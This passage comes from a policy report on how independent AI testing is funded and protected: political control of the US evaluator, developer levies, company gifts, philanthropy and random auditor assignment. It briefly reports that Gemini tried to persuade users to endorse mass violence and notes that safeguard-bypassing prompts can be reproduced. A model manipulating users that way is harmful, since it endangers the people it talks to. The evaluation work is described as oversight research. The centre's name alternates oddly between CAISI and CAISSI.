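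The DeepSeek comparison warrants some caution because CAISI's remit also includes promoting American technology abroad. But anyone who doubts the 94% can download DeepSeek's model and repeat the test. Nobody outside the companies and a few evaluators can do that for an unreleased American model, so the independence of its evaluator matters more.

### How political control can waste these advantages

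By the end of June 2026, CAISI had reportedly been ordered to stop publishing its evaluations. Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials on 30 June asking them to let the centre keep publishing. He argued that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and OpenAI urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

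The halt may not have been total. NIST's website lists a CAISI assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June. If the government is making an exception for Chinese models, the public will hear about faults in those models but not in American ones, which far more Americans use.

CAISSI began reporting informally to the White House in the autumn. According to ABC News, critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while supporters think that a body closer to the president will have more influence and perhaps a bigger budget. A White House official quoted in the report cited by Reuters said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI.

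The supporters are right that a small unit inside a standards agency can easily produce good reports that nobody in power reads. A warning about an unreleased model is useful only if it reaches someone who can act in time. Britain's AISI also sits inside the government and has gained from its links to ministers and intelligence agencies. But CAISSI could brief the White House on urgent findings without taking instructions from it, and the new arrangement had not increased its budget by November.

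Political control could undermine each of the advantages that make up for that small budget. CAISSI can't compel developers, so much of its influence comes from publishing results that customers, journalists and Congress can use. A result that stays inside the White House puts no public pressure on a company. Other parts of the government do have legal power, which the Commerce Department used in June to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. If officials use that power for political reasons, or appear to, developers will expect anything they admit to CAISSI to be used against them. CAISSI could then lose the voluntary access it needs to test American models.

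Comparisons between developers are especially vulnerable to political pressure. If CAISI found that a company the president favoured had a less safe model than a company he was in dispute with, officials would have an obvious reason to withhold the result. Even a fair decision to withhold it would look suspicious, because nobody outside government could check whether it was fair.

Some secrecy is reasonable. A report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards would help attackers until the developer fixed the flaw, and some tests draw on classified information. But an evaluator can keep the method secret and still publish that the safeguards failed. The evaluator could also have the right to say publicly when someone has removed evidence from a report, as METR and Apollo negotiated with developers. METR announced Anthropic's redactions at the top of its assessment. The public learned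 of CAISSI's new reporting line from two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect the people still working there.

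## Who should pay for independent testing

AISI and CAISI get most of their money from taxpayers, so politicians who dislike a finding can cut the evaluator's budget. A government could instead charge developers a compulsory fee, accept gifts, or leave testing to private evaluators, but each option gives a different party the power to withhold the money.

### What CAISSI would need from taxpayers

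IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy of July 2025. With $26 million, CAISI could do a limited version of this work. It could test new American and foreign models for the most serious dangers and write basic standards, but it would have little time for industry or foreign partners. With full funding, it would test more models more often, help intelligence agencies decide what to find out about foreign AI, and help set up a centre where banks and utilities report AI-enabled attacks.

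To get these totals, IFP listed the tasks and estimated how many staff each would need, after talking to people at leading evaluation organisations and comparing its numbers with those of bodies such as AISI. It then multiplied the staff numbers by its flat rate of about $350,000 per person. IFP gives the first four amounts below, and the others are approximate, calculated from its percentages.

| Item in the $84 million budget | Cost per year |
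|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million |
| Leadership and support staff | $12.7 million |
| Other overheads (10% of staff costs) | $6.5 million |
| Contracts and grants (10% of staff costs and overheads) | $7.1 million |
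| Computing (8% of staff costs and overheads) | $5.7 million |

The staff budget would pay for about 185 people, compared with roughly 57 in the limited version. The total depends heavily on pay. If each of the 150 or so specialists in the first four rows cost $500,000 instead of $350,000, IFP's method would give a total of about $113 million. The computing figure is also rough, because IFP bases it on staff costs rather than the price of tests. The computing budget would cover about sixteen tests as expensive as ARC Prize's test of GPT-6 Astra. IFP keeps the total down by assuming other agencies will help build the weapons tests.

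The White House has requested more for CAISSI than it gets now, but much less than $84 million. IFP puts the request for the 2027 financial year at $27 million, while budget slides from NIST (2026) show an increase from $11 million to $28 million. Either sum would just about pay for the limited version. Officials prepared the request before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In the same budget, they proposed cutting laboratory research at NIST, which houses CAISSI, from $844 million to $729 million.

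Congress hasn't settled the matter. In May, a House committee voted 32 to 28 to approve its spending bill (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026), which would cut NIST's research funding by $119 million, according to the committee's Democrats. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary of the Senate version (*Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*) lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate sum for CAISI.

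The financial year began in October, and the government has been running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such laws normally hold agencies to the previous year's spending, so CAISSI can't safely offer jobs that depend on the larger budget.

A separate bill would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money in another law, and even the authorised amount is less than the White House requested.

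The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He acknowledged that nobody can yet know exactly how much the centre needs. The highest comparison comes from IFP, which calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. That figure reflects the size of the American budget, not the cost of testing five leading developers, which is no higher for a larger country.

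IFP also suggests ways to fund CAISSI without waiting for Congress. About 70% of NIST's $1.1 billion research account is flexible, so NIST's leaders could move some of that money to CAISSI. Other agencies could also pay CAISSI to run tests for them. Both would be quicker than a new law, but officials could also withdraw the money at their discretion.

### Making developers pay for their own supervision

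The EU already charges large technology companies for supervising them under the Digital Services Act. The Commission oversees online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year it estimates the cost and divides it among the companies, mainly according to how many EU users each service has. No company has to pay more than 0.05% of its worldwide net profit from the previous year. The first round of fees totalled about €45 million.

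Suppose three companies have the same number of users and supervision costs €45 million, so each owes €15 million. If one made a loss, its cap is zero and it pays nothing. The other two then pay €22.5 million each, provided each made a profit of at least €45 billion. Meta complained about this because an unprofitable company can take just as much work to supervise.

Meta and TikTok challenged the fee in court. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set their fees for 2023. The Commission had set out its method of counting users in those decisions, but the court ruled that it should have used a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The court left the fees in place for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the mistake. The Commission said that the ruling required only a formal correction and that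 the principle of the fee was sound.

The AI Act has no equivalent fee for developers of general-purpose models, but even a low rate could raise a lot of money. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $403 billion in 2025, so a 0.01% levy would raise about $40 million, four times CAISSI's yearly allocation. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025, so it would pay about $2 million at the same rate. It would have to pay 0.42% to cover IFP's $84 million on its own.

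A levy on total revenue therefore falls mostly on Alphabet's advertising business. A levy on AI revenue alone would be fairer, but Alphabet would have to say how much of its search revenue comes from AI, and it would have a reason to report a low figure. Using profit instead, as the EU does for its cap, would limit Alphabet's payment to about $66 million. OpenAI lost billions of dollars in 2025, so it would have paid nothing.

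The case for a levy is that developers create the need for testing and can easily afford it. A compulsory levy also prevents any single developer from punishing an evaluator by withholding payment. If the government bases the total on the cost of supervision, as the EU does, the evaluator's income won't collapse when the industry has a bad year.

But an evaluator funded by fees may come to depend on the companies that pay most. Until 2011 the US Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the savings banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual paid 12–15% of the total. A Senate investigation found that the office had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over about five years without making it fix them. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history. The fees may not have caused the leniency, but they gave the office a reason to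 avoid upsetting the bank. Banks could also change regulator by changing their type of licence, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did when it moved to the office in 2007.

If five AI developers shared the cost of an evaluator equally, each would pay 20%, more than Washington Mutual's share. But they could not take their fees to another regulator if the law required them to pay the same body wherever they were based. American drug companies cannot choose their regulator either, but they help negotiate the FDA's deadlines every five years. An AI levy would be safer if developers had no say in the evaluator's goals.

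A levy would also miss some developers whose models need testing. The US government could not easily collect one from a Chinese company that gives its models away and sells nothing in America. The government should not charge per test while testing is voluntary, because developers could save money by submitting fewer models. A levy on revenue would avoid that problem, but Congress would have to pass it. Congress might then cut CAISI's tax funding by the same amount, unless the law set a minimum for public spending, as the law on drug review fees does.

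### What OpenAI and Anthropic are giving to Britain

AI developers can fund independent testing through gifts without a new law. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab backed by "up to £300mn" of public money and company commitments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic together are contributing up to £200 million.

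The companies' share includes no cash. OpenAI is to provide £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is to provide "up to" £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support. The Cabinet Office doesn't say how it valued the access or the support, or for how many years the companies will provide them. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) and *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (EconoTimes, 2026) also distinguish these contributions from cash.

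Credits can pay for running models but not for a biologist's salary. At the price AISI paid to run Claude Opus on The Last Ones, £100 million in credits would buy about 1.6 million attempts at that test, far more than anyone needs. The lab therefore has £100 million in cash to spend on people, laboratories and anything it has to buy from other suppliers. If it builds its tools around the free models, switching may also be expensive when the credits run out.

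The lab's main job will be to detect outbreaks early and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, not to test the companies' models, so the gift doesn't create the conflict of interest that it would at AISI. But the lab's remit includes biological risks that AI makes worse, and its researchers may hesitate to say that a model is dangerous if the model's developer supplies half their computing. AISI's £120 million share of the October package is public money.

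An evaluator could accept credits more safely if the developer handed them over in advance, could not cancel them, and let the evaluator spend them on any test. These conditions matter less for credits used to test the developer's own model. Developers ought to cover that cost anyway, much as a drug company pays for its own trials.

### Philanthropists and the proposed NIST foundation

Charitable donors give much smaller sums, but they can act quickly. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants by the charity, whose members are entrepreneurs who promise to give away part of their wealth. Three of the grants, worth $763,000 in total, went to AI evaluation. By IFP's estimate, that would pay for about two technical employees at CAISI for a year.

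The largest payment, $500,000, funds tests that the nonprofit FAR.AI is developing for the EU's AI Office to measure whether models manipulate people. FAR.AI had earlier found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused when asked directly. Google then built its own tests and cut the rate at which Gemini complied on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Another $200,000 paid for a team at Apart Research to spend six months working on manipulation for the same office. The last $63,000 went to the EvalEval Coalition for a public dashboard of test results. CAISI has adopted the coalition's format for recording results, which makes them easier to compare.

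The AI Office relied on private donors for some of the work it needed before its legal powers took effect. According to Founders Pledge, Google is the only major developer whose safety framework formally tracks manipulation, so the donors filled a gap. But donors choose which gaps to fill, and a six-month grant can't keep a test up to date for years. Some donors also have ties to developers. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the biggest donors to AI safety, was an early investor in Anthropic.

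A bill before Congress, the EPIC Act, would create a nonprofit foundation to raise money for NIST from companies, charities and others. IFP supports it as a way to fund fellowships and partnerships at CAISI while Congress keeps paying for the core work. The foundation could attract people who would not join the government permanently, but it would also let developers fund the body that tests them.

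A similar foundation at another American agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), did not keep donors away from the people designing a study. The NIH planned a $100 million trial of moderate drinking, and five alcohol companies pledged about $68 million of that through the foundation. In 2018 the NIH stopped the trial after learning that its staff had sought the companies' support. Reviewers concluded that these early contacts appeared to have biased the plans towards finding a health benefit. The trial was also too small and too short to show whether drinking raised the risk of cancer. A NIST foundation could reduce the risk of such influence by refusing developers' money for anything connected with testing.

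### Regulatory markets

Developers could also pay private evaluators directly. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments require developers to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. The government would set the required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars, and license regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Each developer would choose and pay one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

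A private regulator could use developers' fees to match developers' salaries, which would directly address the pay gap. The government would need fewer specialists, since it would oversee a few regulators rather than every model. But to judge those regulators, it needs an outcome it can measure. It can count injuries per mile for driverless cars, but it can't wait for a biological attack to learn that a regulator was careless. Developers would also prefer a lenient regulator, just as companies issuing debt could look for a lenient rating agency.

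Hadfield and Clark rely on government checks to prevent this, and the details of those checks matter. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled a market in which the government pays private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Developers behave well when they know their regulator is good at its job, so a good regulator catches nobody and earns nothing, which gives regulators little reason to improve. *Both Eyes Open* recommends paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. But the government needs competent testers of its own to know what a regulator has missed.

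Several current proposals use parts of this idea. A California bill, SB 813, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have received some protection in lawsuits, but the bill stalled in 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers of the riskiest models to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. AVERI, an institute founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants audits of whole companies as well as individual models. It proposes four levels of assurance, from brief checks with limited access to checks thorough enough to support a treaty between rival countries.

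### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

If developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors have a reason to please them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much harm this can do. Since 1996, many polluting factories there had been required to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 factories. They left 240 under the old system and randomly chose the other 233 for a new one with several changes:

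- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so the difference wasn't simply due to better auditors.

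The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the old system, a modest improvement that came mostly from the worst polluters. Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, they can't say how much each contributed. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for its audits.

The same researchers ran another experiment in Gujarat, published in 2018, in which the regulator inspected randomly chosen factories about twice as often as before. Average pollution hardly changed. The regulator had already been concentrating on the factories it most suspected, so most of the extra visits went to places with less to find. Paying for more inspections achieved less than changing whom the auditors worked for, although the new audit system also cost money.

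### Assigning AI auditors from a central pool

METR and Transluce avoid part of the Gujarat problem by refusing payment, but they still depend on developers to invite them back, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Removing that reason would require a public body to choose the evaluator.

Assigning auditors at random is harder with a handful of developers than with hundreds of factories. Only a few organisations could audit a leading model, and each would soon have audited every developer. Even so, being lenient would not make an auditor more likely to get the next job. Developers could reasonably object to an auditor on security grounds, but the public body should decide whether the objection is valid. Auditors might also hope that a developer would later hire or buy them, and random assignment would not prevent this.

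Repeating the measurements would be harder still. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings, but two competent evaluators can get very different scores from the same model by setting it up differently. If auditors lost money whenever their scores disagreed, they might all adopt the same methods and miss the same dangers. It would be better to penalise an auditor only for missing a failure that a second evaluator found and could reproduce with the same access and a similar budget. For example, a prompt that gets past a safeguard is easy to try again on the same version of the model.

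The cost would be manageable. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year, an audit costs $1 million, and a second evaluator repeats one audit in five. The pool would need $24 million a year, or $4.8 million per developer. A levy could raise that, and a public evaluator such as CAISSI could assign the auditors and check their work. It would need enough specialists to recognise a poor audit, which is fewer than it would need to carry out all twenty audits itself.
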